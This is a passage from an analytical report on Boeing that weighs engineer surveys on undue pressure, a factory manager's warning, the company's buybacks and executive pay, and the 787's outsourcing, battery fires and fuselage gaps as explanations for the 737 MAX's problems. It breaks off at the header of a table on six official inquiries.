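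The two groups agree about the company's purpose, even though they disagree about whether they like the company. Their agreement supports the first link better than any of the morale scores do. Their disagreement means that an average score can improve simply because older workers retire.

### Pressure on the engineers who approve designs

The surveys most relevant to safety covered Boeing's authorized representatives. Boeing surveyed them in 2016 and 2019, the FAA interviewed some of them in 2021, and Integrity Lab, a firm run by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, surveyed them for Boeing in 2022.

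| Date | Conducted by | Who took part | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | more than 520 people | 39% | |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| May to July 2021 | FAA | 32 people interviewed | 35% had concerns about their independence | |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

The 2016 survey is the most important for the MAX because Boeing carried it out while its engineers were certifying the aircraft. The first crash was nearly two years away, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which received the results from a whistleblower, found that 80% of those who reported undue pressure, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and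 the confusion of serving as both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative.

An early Business Insider report, relying on the Wall Street Journal, put the share of respondents who felt pressure that year at 29%. The committee's figure of 39% is better because it comes from Boeing's own presentation of the results, which the committee published. Business Insider also noted that more than 80% of respondents were confident that they could raise concerns about pressure. Muilenburg made a similar defence to Congress, saying that 97% understood how to report it. Both figures are encouraging, but they concern the reporting of pressure rather than how many employees felt it.

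The 2019 figures also differ between sources. Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* gives 44% for undue pressure, while Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives 40.1% for interference. Both are close to the 2016 result, so the crashes had apparently not made engineers much more likely to report pressure. This is one more reason to take the 2016 figure seriously.

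The 2021 figure is a much weaker statistic. According to Stars and Stripes, the FAA interviewed 32 people, so 35% is about 11 of them. Even if the agency had picked them at random, the true share among all 1,400 members of the unit could have been between about 20% and 50%. The interviewees' comments are more useful. One employee described a view within Boeing that the representatives were "supposed to be a rubber stamp", and another said that raising issues was "not appreciated".

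By 2022 the share reporting interference had fallen by about two thirds, but part of the drop may reflect changes in the survey and in who answered it. An outside firm ran the survey for the first time, after working with the FAA on the questions. Gates notes that experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and that the FAA had complained that the younger employees Boeing appointed lacked expertise. If new certification engineers resemble the new hires Grunberg and Moore interviewed, they would have rated the company more favorably even if interference had not fallen.

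One question in the 2022 survey avoids most of these problems because respondents said directly whether interference was getting better or worse. About 49% said it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. That looks like real but modest progress, though in 2024 an expert panel was still warning about possible retaliation.

Soltes pointed out that around 20% of employees at any large multinational fear retaliation, so Boeing's 24% is fairly ordinary. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, thought it was a terrible result. Dostert has the better argument, because the FAA depends on these particular employees to tell it when something is wrong with an aircraft.

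The surveys show that many authorized representatives felt under pressure while Boeing was developing the MAX. They can't show that this pressure was new, because nobody has published a comparable survey from before the merger. Boeing's engineers may have felt just as much pressure over the 747 in the 1960s. The surveys also don't show where the pressure came from, since competition with Airbus would produce tight schedules even at a company that ignored its share price.

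The government also had some responsibility for this arrangement. Until 2009 the FAA appointed the engineers who did much of this work, and they dealt directly with the agency. Since then Boeing has selected and managed them, under a structure the FAA approved. In 2021 an FAA official wrote to Boeing that this structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". In this case authority moved from engineers to managers at least partly because regulation changed.

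### A manager who asked Boeing to stop the line

Surveys rarely show what happened after someone raised a concern. The best-documented case is that of Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain and senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, he wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory. Pierson wrote that workers were exhausted, that some were bypassing established procedures, and that he was now "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He advised stopping the production line until the factory had caught up.

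Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule after it. But it took more than five weeks to arrange a meeting. At the meeting, Pierson pointed out that the military would stop an operation that showed such signs of trouble. According to Pierson, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising output, and Pierson retired early that August.

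Pierson's emails survive, so his warning is documented, but the account of Campbell's remark relies on memory. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns but had not changed the production rate. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. Pierson had no part in designing the aircraft and didn't know about MCAS. The episode is therefore evidence of how Boeing's managers weighed safety against schedule, but not direct evidence of why MCAS relied on one sensor.

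The surveys don't show whether Boeing's share price had anything to do with the pressure, but a newspaper report offers some evidence that it did. In September 2018, a month before the Lion Air crash, the Seattle Times reported that the Renton factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. Some work groups had asked their managers about stopping the line to catch up. The managers refused, citing the harm to suppliers, airlines and Boeing's stock price.

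The first two reasons would apply at any planemaker, and the newspaper's account doesn't show how much the third mattered. But Boeing stopped the lines when it faced a similar choice in October 1997, after its factories had fallen badly behind.

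## Where Boeing's money went, 2011 to 2019

At the start of 2011 Boeing had not decided to re-engine the 737. James Albaugh, who ran the airliner division, preferred to replace it with a new small airplane. By August Boeing had dropped that idea and announced the 737 MAX, and from 2013 it spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares. Because that spending began after Boeing had chosen the MAX, the dates don't fit very well with critics' usual argument that shareholders got the money that should have paid for a new aircraft. Boeing's financial accounts do support parts of that argument.

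### The decision to re-engine the 737

Since 2005, a Boeing project called Yellowstone had included an all-new successor to the 737, according to William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç, economists who examined the company's finances for The American Prospect in 2019. But a new design would have taken years longer than putting new engines on the existing plane, and by 2011 Airbus was already selling the A320neo.

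American Airlines pushed Boeing into launching the 737 MAX. In 2011 the airline, until then a Boeing-only customer, warned that it was about to buy from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus jets, 130 of them A320neos. It also told Boeing it would take 100 737s of the existing model and another 100 with new engines, a version Boeing hadn't yet launched. Boeing announced the MAX the following month. Southwest Airlines also wanted an updated 737, partly to save on pilot training.

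Competition from Airbus fits this sequence better than the financial explanation does. Boeing's shareholders presumably wanted much the same thing in August as in January, but one of its most loyal customers had just turned to Airbus.

Lazonick and Sakinç would answer that Boeing should have started developing a new aircraft long before then. From 2004 to 2008, when they think the need for one was already clear, Boeing spent $11.0 billion on buybacks and $4.8 billion on dividends. This spending suggests that Boeing could have afforded a new aircraft, but it was developing the 787 in the same years and may not have had enough experienced engineers for two new airliners at once.

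### What a new aircraft would have cost

In 2011 Boeing's finance chief, James Bell, estimated that a new family of single-aisle jets would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, according to *April 2024 Letter* (Aboulafia, 2024). Re-engining the 737 was expected to cost about $3 billion. Lazonick and Sakinç put the difference at $7 billion.

These numbers deserve little weight because Boeing had just spent far more than it planned on the 787. Later estimates are no firmer. In 2024 David Calhoun, then chief executive, said that a new jet would cost $50 billion. Aboulafia called this ridiculous. He estimated that Bell's figure came to about $15 billion after inflation, and pointed out that Boeing's airliner division had spent only $50.3 billion on all its research and development from 1999 to 2023.

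Calhoun's figure does look inflated, but research and development is only part of what a new airliner costs. The planemaker must also buy tooling and build the first aircraft at a far higher cost than later ones, and Boeing records much of this spending as inventory. Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2014), its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows that its investment in inventories grew by $21.7 billion over the three years from 2011 to 2013, mostly because of the 787. The whole company spent about half that much on research and development in those years. Boeing expected to recover the money from later deliveries, but it had to find the cash in the meantime.

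A cautious finance chief in 2011 could reasonably have feared a bill well above $12 billion. Boeing didn't look especially rich at the time, either. Its free cash flow (operating cash flow less spending on plant and equipment) was $4.4 billion in 2009, $1.8 billion in 2010 and $2.3 billion in 2011. Still, an extra $7 billion spread over seven years is $1 billion a year, which Boeing could have afforded even then if the programme had stayed on budget.

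### The payouts

Boeing bought back no shares in 2011 or 2012, and the table shows what it did after that. The yearly buyback figures up to 2018 come from Lazonick and Sakinç, and the other figures come from Boeing's annual reports. The average number of shares is each year's earnings divided by earnings per share.

| Year | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Buybacks ($ billion) | Dividends declared per share ($) | Research and development ($ billion) | Average shares (million) |
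|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.70 | 3.9 | 745 |
| 2012 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.81 | 3.3 | 757 |
| 2013 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 2.19 | 3.1 | 760 |
| 2014 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 3.10 | | 729 |
| 2015 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 3.82 | 3.3 | 688 |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 4.69 | 4.6 | 636 |
| 2017 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.97 | 3.2 | 603 |
| 2018 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 7.19 | 3.3 | 580 |
| 2019 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 8.22 | 3.2 | 568 |

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus spending on plant and equipment. Boeing spent roughly $2 billion a year on these, so the two measures rose and fell together. Free cash flow reached $11.6 billion in 2017 and $13.6 billion in 2018 (Boeing, 2019), then fell to minus $4.3 billion in 2019, with the MAX grounded (Boeing, 2020).

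Lazonick and Sakinç calculate that from the start of 2013 to March 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion on buybacks, equal to 104% of its profits, and $17.4 billion on dividends, equal to another 42%. A company can pay out more than its profits for a while if its customers pay in advance, as airlines do. By the end of 2012, Boeing had more than 2,500 orders for the MAX, worth an estimated $140 billion. According to Lazonick and Sakinç, managers were paying shareholders with deposits on aircraft Boeing hadn't yet built.

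Boeing also drew on its savings and borrowed more. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $15.3 billion at the end of 2013 to $8.6 billion at the end of 2018, while its debt rose from $9.6 billion to $13.8 billion. Some of that money went on KLX, an aircraft-parts business it bought in 2018, but payouts to shareholders were much larger. Boeing therefore had less in reserve when regulators grounded the MAX, and by the end of 2019 its debt had almost doubled to $27.3 billion.

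On 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20% and authorised another $20 billion of buybacks. The company spent $2.3 billion on its own shares in the first quarter of 2019, apparently all of it before the second crash. These decisions suggest that the directors didn't see the first crash as a serious threat to Boeing's most important product. The payouts don't mean that the repair to MCAS was underfunded, because rewriting software is cheap by Boeing's standards.

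### Earnings per share and executives' pay

Boeing's results from 2013 to 2016 show how buybacks can make earnings per share grow much faster than profit. Boeing's profit rose by 7%, from $4.59 billion to $4.90 billion. But the average number of shares fell by 16%, so earnings per share rose by 28%, from $6.03 to $7.70.

A buyback that raises earnings per share doesn't automatically make shareholders richer, because the company has also spent cash. Suppose a company has ten shares worth $10 each, and $20 of its $100 value is cash. If it spends the $20 on two of its shares, the remaining eight are shares in a business worth $80, so each is still worth $10. A buyback raises the value of the remaining shares only if the company pays less than the shares it buys are worth, or if investors take the buyback as good news or are impressed by the higher earnings per share.

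Just before Dennis Muilenburg became chief executive, Boeing told shareholders that from 2014 a significant part of its top executives' long-term pay would depend on how its total shareholder return compared with that of 24 other companies. Total shareholder return is the rise in the share price plus dividends, as a percentage of the starting price. A share that goes from $100 to $115 and pays $3 in dividends has returned 18%. The comparison kept executives from being rewarded for a rise in the whole stock market. But the pay arrangement also meant that executives who launched an expensive new aircraft would be paid less if investors disliked it.

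Lazonick and Sakinç calculate that Muilenburg received $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, although his salary never exceeded $1.7 million a year. Gains on shares and stock options made up 51% of the total. Another 34% came from bonuses that depended on profit and, later, on a more complicated set of financial measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives reasons to avoid this kind of pay.

The 2014 rule on shareholder return came three years after Boeing launched the MAX, so it can't explain that decision, but it was in force for most of the period when Boeing was designing and certifying the aircraft. Executive pay already rewarded share price and profit before the rule. James McNerney, who launched the MAX, received $242.5 million from 2005 to 2015, of which 39% came from shares and 35% from bonuses based on profit. The rule probably strengthened an incentive that executives already had.

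### Did the payouts replace a new aircraft?

Lazonick and Sakinç point out that the $7 billion Boeing saved by re-engining the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft is about what it spent on buybacks in an average year after 2013. They ask whether its managers in effect used the money for a new aircraft to prop up the share price, but leave the question for further investigation.

Over the decade as a whole, Boeing had enough cash to build a new airliner, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain why it didn't. Building one instead of re-engining would have cost an extra $7 billion, only 16% of the $43.1 billion Boeing spent on buybacks, so it could have built the new aircraft and still bought back $36 billion of its shares. Even if the aircraft had cost $24 billion, twice Bell's upper estimate, the extra cost over re-engining would have been about half of the buybacks.

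This weakens the simplest version of the financialization explanation, in which shareholders took money that engineers needed. It also means Boeing's managers can't cite a lack of money as an excuse for turning down a new aircraft. The accounts alone don't explain that decision. Managers may have feared disappointing investors, losing more airlines to Airbus during the extra years a new design would take, or repeating the delays and cost overruns of the 787.

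The order of events is also a problem for the critics. Boeing decided to re-engine the 737 in 2011 and began its large buybacks in 2013 and 2014, so the buybacks can't have used up money that it needed in 2011. The MAX largely made the buybacks possible, as Lazonick and Sakinç's own account of the MAX orders implies.

But managers can also act on payouts they hope to make later. Boeing's board had authorised $7 billion of buybacks in October 2007, and the company's later filings imply that about $3.6 billion was still unused in 2011. Boeing had only paused its buybacks during the financial crisis. An executive who expected them to resume would have found the cheaper aircraft more attractive, because it would bring in cash sooner. Boeing's internal forecasts from 2011 could show whether anyone reasoned this way. If managers compared the two aircraft mainly by their effect on free cash flow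 and earnings per share, the critics would have a much stronger case than they can make from the annual reports.

In the end, re-engining saved Boeing no money. Boeing (2020) estimated that the grounding would cost it $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines after insurance, $6.3 billion in higher production costs, and about $4.0 billion to stop and restart the assembly line. The total, about $18.6 billion, is more than two and a half times the original saving, and Boeing made these estimates before most of the later delays. Nobody in 2011 could have predicted these costs, and a new aircraft might also have had expensive faults.

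### Were the buybacks a mistake?

Whether buybacks waste money is partly a separate question from whether they make a company's products less safe. Scholars including Jesse Fried, Charles Wang and Alex Edmans have defended buybacks in general, roughly on the grounds that shareholders who sell can put the cash into other companies, perhaps ones with better projects.

Lazonick and Sakinç reject the idea that Boeing was "returning" money to shareholders. They calculate that the company has raised only $911 million, in 2018 dollars, from public share issues since listing its shares in 1934, and they argue that taxpayers and employees contributed far more to its success. This is a reasonable argument about who deserves the money, but it has little to do with whether Boeing was investing enough. In any company that has been listed for a long time, most shareholders bought their shares from other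 investors and paid for the same rights as the original buyers.

They also charge that managers used buybacks to give "manipulative boosts" to the share price. Boeing's share price rose by a factor of 6.7 between January 2013 and March 2019, but the number of shares fell by only about a quarter, which on its own would raise earnings per share by about a third. Most of the rise must have come from higher profits and from investors' growing optimism about future profits. The buybacks may have caused some of that optimism, but MAX orders and deliveries probably caused far more of it.

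In November 2022 the aviation news site Leeham News harshly criticised Calhoun's decision not to launch a new airplane until the next decade. It wrote that Boeing had shifted from engineering to shareholder value, and compared its path to McDonnell Douglas's long decline (Leeham News, 2022). Five months later the site published what it called a contrarian view. Hamilton (2023), in *Pontifications*, still favoured a balance between payouts and new products, but suggested judging the buybacks as an investment. From 2013 to 2019 Boeing bought 252.9 million shares for $43.5 billion. At the April 2023 price of about $208, they would have been worth $52.6 billion, a gain of $9.1 billion.

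The column proposed that Boeing sell the shares again and pay off most of its $57.5 billion in debt. It noted that Boeing had already put $3 billion of its stock into its pension fund in late 2020, which saved cash when the company badly needed it.

The arithmetic is right, but shares that a company has bought back aren't an ordinary investment. Boeing's balance sheet subtracts them from shareholders' equity instead of listing them as an asset. Reselling them would have been the same as issuing new shares, and would have increased the number of shares outstanding by more than a third. The share price would very likely have fallen well before Boeing had sold them all.

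The gain was also only 21% over several years, based on the average of $172 a share that Boeing paid. Boeing spent more on buybacks when its shares were expensive. In 2016 it spent $7.0 billion on 55.1 million shares, at an average of $127 each. In 2018 it spent $9.0 billion on only 26.1 million, at an average of $345. Hamilton concedes in the column that the last two years of purchases hurt. A manager who saw buybacks purely as an investment would have spent less as the price rose.

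### Research, staff and safety

Fortune (2026) attributes Boeing's soaring profits in 2017 and 2018 largely to holding down research and the workforce relative to sales, strategies that it says "robbed from the future". Boeing's annual reports confirm that research and development fell from 5.7% of revenue in 2011 to 3.2% in 2018. They also confirm that the number of employees fell from 171,700 in 2011 to 140,800 in 2017, while revenue rose by more than a third.

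Most of the fall in research spending had happened by 2013. Boeing put it down mainly to lower spending on the 787 and a new version of the 747 as their development wound down, while spending on the MAX was rising. After that, research spending mostly stayed between $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion a year. Boeing started nothing as ambitious after finishing the 787, and it gave shareholders the extra cash as sales grew rather than slashing research to pay them.

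The one apparent exception was 2016, when reported research and development spending jumped to $4.6 billion. That included $1.2 billion for two 787 test aircraft, whose cost Boeing moved from inventory to research after deciding that nobody would buy them. Without that change, research spending would have been about $3.4 billion.

None of these figures measures spending on safety, because Boeing doesn't report it separately. The salaries of its authorized representatives and the cost of its engineers' work on hazard analysis are included in much larger totals. A fall in the total workforce could mean that Boeing had fewer safety engineers, or that more efficient factories needed fewer assembly workers.

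Boeing's method of accounting for airliners makes the details even harder to see. The company estimates the costs and sales of a whole programme, which in 2017 meant 9,800 aircraft for the 737, and charges each delivery with an average share of the cost. If managers cut back on inspections one year, the saving would be spread over thousands of aircraft and many years, and an outside investor would have almost no chance of noticing it. Stein's model predicts cuts of this kind, but Boeing's accounts can neither confirm nor rule them out.

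A shortage of money is a poor explanation for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, because the aircraft already carried the second sensor that Boeing's later fix uses. If financial pressure contributed to the design, it probably did so through deadlines and the wish to avoid extra pilot training, which don't appear in a cash flow statement.

### Payouts since the grounding

Boeing suspended its buybacks in April 2019 but kept paying dividends for the rest of that year, including $1.2 billion in the last quarter, after it had stopped delivering the MAX. Both were still suspended in April 2023, according to Hamilton.

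Boeing has had little cash to pay out since. Boeing (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $823 million for the first half of 2026, although the second quarter was positive. Its finance chief has forecast $2 billion for the full year (CAPA, *Boeing CFO forecasts USD2bn free cash flow for 2026*). Airbus, by contrast, has begun a buyback of up to €5 billion (*Airbus startet Aktienrückkauf für bis zu fünf Milliarden Euro*, 2026).

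Kelly Ortberg expects Boeing's free cash flow to reach $10 billion a year eventually, and Fortune reports predictions that this will happen around 2028. Boeing would then have enough money to resume large payouts or develop a new aircraft, and quite possibly both.

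## The 787 programme as a case study of outsourcing

Boeing's accounts show how much cash went to shareholders, but not how financial aims changed its engineers' work. The 787 Dreamliner, an all-new airliner that Boeing began developing in 2004, gives better evidence of that. Boeing outsourced much of the design and manufacturing, largely to save money, and its own executives later said it had outsourced too much.

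### The plan

Boeing had always bought many parts from outside. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), suppliers did about 64% of the work on its existing models by value, although engines made up around half of that share. On the 787, suppliers also took over work that Boeing had previously done itself. Partners would design and build large sections of the aircraft, fit much of the equipment inside them and pay part of the development cost. Boeing would then join the sections together.

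Dan Becker, Boeing's vice president for manufacturing and quality, told the newspaper that he expected more "risk-sharing partners" because the company wanted to "dramatically reduce the cost of introducing an airplane". Boeing's head of engineering expected to need half as many engineers as on the 777, the company's previous all-new airliner.

Boeing also had reasons to outsource that had little to do with its share price. It sold 70% of its products abroad, and some foreign customers wanted a share of the work in return for their orders. Japanese manufacturers had been making parts of Boeing's large jets for years.

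### Return on net assets

Boeing's managers had favoured return on net assets, the ratio of profit to assets, since the merger. Risk-sharing partners raise this ratio because their factories and tools don't appear in Boeing's accounts.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new airliner needs an investment of $10 billion and will earn $1.2 billion a year. Boeing can pay for everything itself or find partners who will put up $6 billion in exchange for half the profit. Any cost overrun adds to the assets tied up.

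| | Boeing alone | With partners |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's investment | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Boeing's annual profit | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Return on net assets | 12% | 15% |
| Return if Boeing pays for a $3 billion overrun | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The partnership looks better at first, although Boeing earns half as much. Boeing gives up $600 million a year to avoid investing $6 billion. Leaving risk aside, shareholders gain only if Boeing can earn more than 10% a year on that $6 billion elsewhere.

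The overrun matters even more, because the plan works only if the partners share the risk. If they paid their 60% share of the overrun, Boeing's return would be 11.5%, still better than if it built the aircraft alone. But if Boeing had to pay for all of it, its return would be lower than if it did everything in-house.

The Los Angeles Times (2011) called the 787 "the ultimate reproach against RONA", or return on net assets. It is harder to establish whether the ratio itself drove the decision to outsource. In 2003, a bleak time for the industry, Becker talked about the cost of development. A planemaker that was simply short of cash might have made the same choice. In either case, a financial aim determined how Boeing would design and build the aircraft.

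### Hart-Smith's warning

In February 2001 John Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer known worldwide for his work on structural joints, presented an internal paper, *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), at a company symposium in St Louis. He argued that outsourcing had ruined the airliner business of McDonnell Douglas, his previous employer. On the DC-10, he wrote, the subcontractors made all the profits and the manufacturer absorbed all the overruns.

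Hart-Smith argued that a planemaker can't let an important supplier fail, because one missing section stops the whole assembly line and the planemaker may then owe penalties to every other supplier. So it sends help, accepts higher costs or, if necessary, buys the supplier. It can't recover the money from airlines, because competition limits what they will pay. He noted that when McDonnell Douglas was planning the MD-12, a very large airliner, almost all the potential suppliers preferred to be subcontractors rather than risk-sharing partners. He suspected that they understood the risks better than the planemaker did.

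He also asked whether a 5% profit on a quarter of the work wasn't worth more than a 15% profit on 2% of it. On a $100 million aircraft, the larger share would earn a profit of $1.25 million and the smaller one $300,000. A company that kept only the smaller share would look more profitable, but it would never have enough cash to develop its next aircraft.

Hart-Smith thought that accounting methods hid the full cost of outsourcing. When a company outsources a part, it still has to write a detailed specification, send inspectors, pay for transport and fix pieces that don't fit. Its accountants charge these costs as overhead to the work that remains in-house. That work then looks expensive, so managers outsource more of it.

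He did think outsourcing made sense for engines, and for parts that need costly machines one planemaker couldn't keep busy. He also thought Airbus had shown that a planemaker could spread work among several factories economically if it planned thoroughly. But he wanted Boeing to keep enough manufacturing in-house for future engineers to learn how to develop an aircraft.

Hart-Smith's paper spread quickly inside Boeing and leaked to the unions. A Deutsche Bank analyst told The Seattle Times that it was "more of a rant than anything". It does rely heavily on one company's history and gives few figures. It warns of cost, delay and lost skills, not accidents. Hart-Smith mainly objected that outsourcing would be bad for business, so his argument defends the interests of Boeing's shareholders as much as it criticises running the company for them.

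### Delay, overruns and buying back the work

In 2003 Boeing expected the 787 to enter service by 2008. It first flew in December 2009, and Boeing delivered the first one to an airline in September 2011, more than three years late.

Some partners had never done such work before. By late 2007 Mike Bair, who had run the programme, was complaining about them in public. "Some of these guys we won't use again," he said in a speech quoted in *November 2007 Letter* (Aboulafia, 2007). He wanted suppliers on the next aircraft to put their factories beside Boeing's.

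Boeing sent its own engineers to help suppliers around the world, and it bought the South Carolina factory where Vought Aircraft Industries made rear fuselage sections. SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner* puts the price at about $580 million in cash, plus advances to Vought that Boeing agreed not to recover. Hart-Smith had predicted this kind of rescue. Boeing later did something similar with Spirit AeroSystems, a fuselage maker created from factories Boeing had sold in 2005. A strike by 27,000 Boeing machinists, which began in autumn 2008 and lasted more than seven weeks, also contributed to the delay.

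Estimates of the 787's total cost vary. Daily Kos, quoting The Seattle Times, gives analysts' estimates of $12 billion to $18 billion on top of the $5 billion Boeing had planned to spend, for a total of 3.4 to 4.6 times the plan. IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing at 100* puts the total at more than five times the initial budget. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate counts, but on any of these figures the partners failed to protect Boeing from an overrun, and Boeing even compensated some of them.

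James Albaugh, the head of the airliner division, admitted in 2011 that Boeing had given work to inexperienced suppliers and hadn't supervised them closely enough. According to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, he also said that Boeing had spent more on the recovery than it would have spent keeping the important work close to home. A year later James McNerney, then chief executive, said that Boeing had been "lemming-like" in extending its supply chains too far "in the name of low cost", and had in some cases lost control of quality.

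These admissions are good evidence that cost targets shaped the programme and that authority over the design moved away from Boeing's engineers. Both men had some reason to be frank, since the plan predated them. Boeing had settled on it before McNerney became chief executive in 2005.

### The battery fires

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A lithium-ion battery had caught fire. The passengers had already left, and the only injury was minor, to a firefighter. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, which made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet.

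Boeing had calculated that a battery cell would overheat and vent its contents about once in every 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), this happened twice in less than 52,000 hours, more than 380 times the predicted rate. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of even one such event in that time would have been about 0.5%.

Boeing had also wrongly assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would affect only that cell and wouldn't start a fire. In Boston the heat spread through all eight cells. The NTSB found that, in its safety assessment, Boeing neither justified this assumption nor considered what would happen if it was wrong. The FAA missed the problem too, and didn't require a test that would have exposed it.

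Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to develop and make the batteries. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's inspections couldn't reliably detect manufacturing defects. The FAA oversaw Boeing, Boeing oversaw Thales, and Thales oversaw GS Yuasa, but the NTSB found that all three had failed to bring the manufacturing up to industry standards through their oversight.

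The NTSB blamed the battery failure on gaps in Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's failure to notice them. Any planemaker would have bought its batteries from a specialist, and even Hart-Smith accepted that such systems have to be bought in. Outsourcing helps explain the poor control of manufacturing, but it explains much less about why Boeing's own engineers accepted an untested assumption.

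The grounding lasted about three months. Boeing enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, and changed the battery so that heat was less likely to spread between cells.

### Charleston and the gaps in the fuselage

Boeing bought Vought's factory in North Charleston and added a final assembly line there. In 2019 John Barnett, a former quality manager at the site, said publicly that workers had left sharp metal shavings near electrical wiring and that managers had ignored his warnings. Boeing disputed his account.

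Between late 2020 and August 2022, Boeing delivered almost no 787s apart from a few in the spring of 2021. It had found gaps between fuselage sections that were wider than the design allowed. Workers are supposed to fill such gaps with thin pieces called shims, because forcing the parts together puts lasting stress on the structure. Hart-Smith had warned in 2001 that separately finished fuselage sections are hard to join, and that some work near the joints should therefore wait until final assembly.

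In 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, alleged that Boeing took shortcuts at these joints. Rose (2024), in *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*, reported his fear that the fuselage could eventually break apart in flight. Boeing said the gaps posed no risk. Gates, in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*, reported that a former engineer defended the aircraft even though he had lost influence at Boeing after criticising it.

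Everyone agrees that there were gaps, but not on whether they matter. Years of safe flying can't fully settle that question, because Salehpour is concerned about damage that builds up over decades.

The delivery halts are hard to explain by outsourcing alone. By 2020 Boeing had owned the Charleston factory for more than a decade, so buying back the work hadn't been enough to restore quality. One explanation is that the factory lacked the experienced workforce Boeing had in Seattle. Another is that Boeing's managers put the schedule first wherever they were in charge.

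CALCE, a University of Maryland research centre, takes a harsher view of the whole programme. Its *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) summarises research by some of its staff, who concluded that Boeing's "light-touch" control of suppliers compromised safety as well as efficiency. They cite fuselage gaps, parts that didn't meet specifications and repeated breaches of manufacturing rules. This evidence shows that Boeing's safeguards were weaker than they should have been, but not how much more likely an accident became.

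### Too many changes at once

The 787 would have been difficult to develop under any business plan. The Everett Herald's *From the start, Boeing 787 program was rushed* reports that half the aircraft's structure was carbon-fibre composite, that it used lithium-ion batteries in a new role, and that several of its systems ran on electricity instead of the usual hot air from the engines. In June 2006 Boeing announced that it had found bubbles in the composite of a prototype section.

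Outsourcing does not always end badly. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared it at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found results ranging from great success to severe delays. Embraer, a Brazilian planemaker, had pioneered the approach.

After the battery fires, a joint team from Boeing and the FAA reviewed the 787's other important systems, leaving the batteries to the accident investigators. Seven of the team's thirteen members worked for Boeing. Its report, the FAA's *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014), concluded that the 787 met its intended level of safety and had been about as reliable in its first 16 months as earlier new Boeing jets. The team thought neither the new technology nor the use of suppliers was the direct cause of the faults it examined.

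The details of the review reflect worse on the business plan than its conclusion does. Companies at the bottom of the supply chain sometimes did not receive complete design requirements, and some suppliers guessed what Boeing wanted without asking. One design change made it possible to fit an ordinary fuel-tank door where the aircraft needed an impact-resistant one. The review team attributed such faults to communication problems that any large programme might have. But a company that adds several layers of suppliers should expect more of these problems, and the team itself found that the plan had magnified the difficulties in manufacturing.

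The 787's new technology and its outsourcing probably made each other harder to manage. Suppliers need precise specifications, which are hardest to write for something nobody has built before. Boeing might have managed a composite aircraft built mostly in its own factories, or a conventional one built mostly by partners. Its decision to combine a composite design with heavy outsourcing, using half as many engineers as on the 777, is hard to defend on engineering grounds.

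### The fatal-accident record

The 787 carried passengers for more than 13 years without a fatal accident. On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad. According to IANS's *'Will be out soon'* (2026), the crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

India's investigators published a preliminary report on the Air India crash in July 2025. On 18 November 2026 a government lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). The court was hearing a request from the captain's father for an independent inquiry. Until the investigators publish their final findings, the crash is not evidence for or against any claim about how Boeing built the aircraft.

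The 787, the most heavily outsourced airliner in Boeing's history, has a much better safety record than the 737 MAX, a modest update of an old design. If outsourcing and cost targets were enough to cause fatal crashes, the 787 should have been the more dangerous aircraft.

The 787 may still have contributed indirectly to the MAX crashes. Boeing had not delivered any 787s when it chose to re-engine the 737, and if the programme had been better run, Boeing might have been more prepared to design a replacement instead.

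## What accident investigators, Congress and the courts found

Boeing's accounts and the history of the 787 show that financial aims influenced the company, but not how those aims affected the design of the MAX. Official investigators could trace that because they obtained the emails, meeting notes and test records of the people who designed the aircraft and won its approval. They documented pressure from schedules, training costs and competition with Airbus in great detail, but found much less about shareholders.

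### Six inquiries

| Inquiry | Mandate | Access | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
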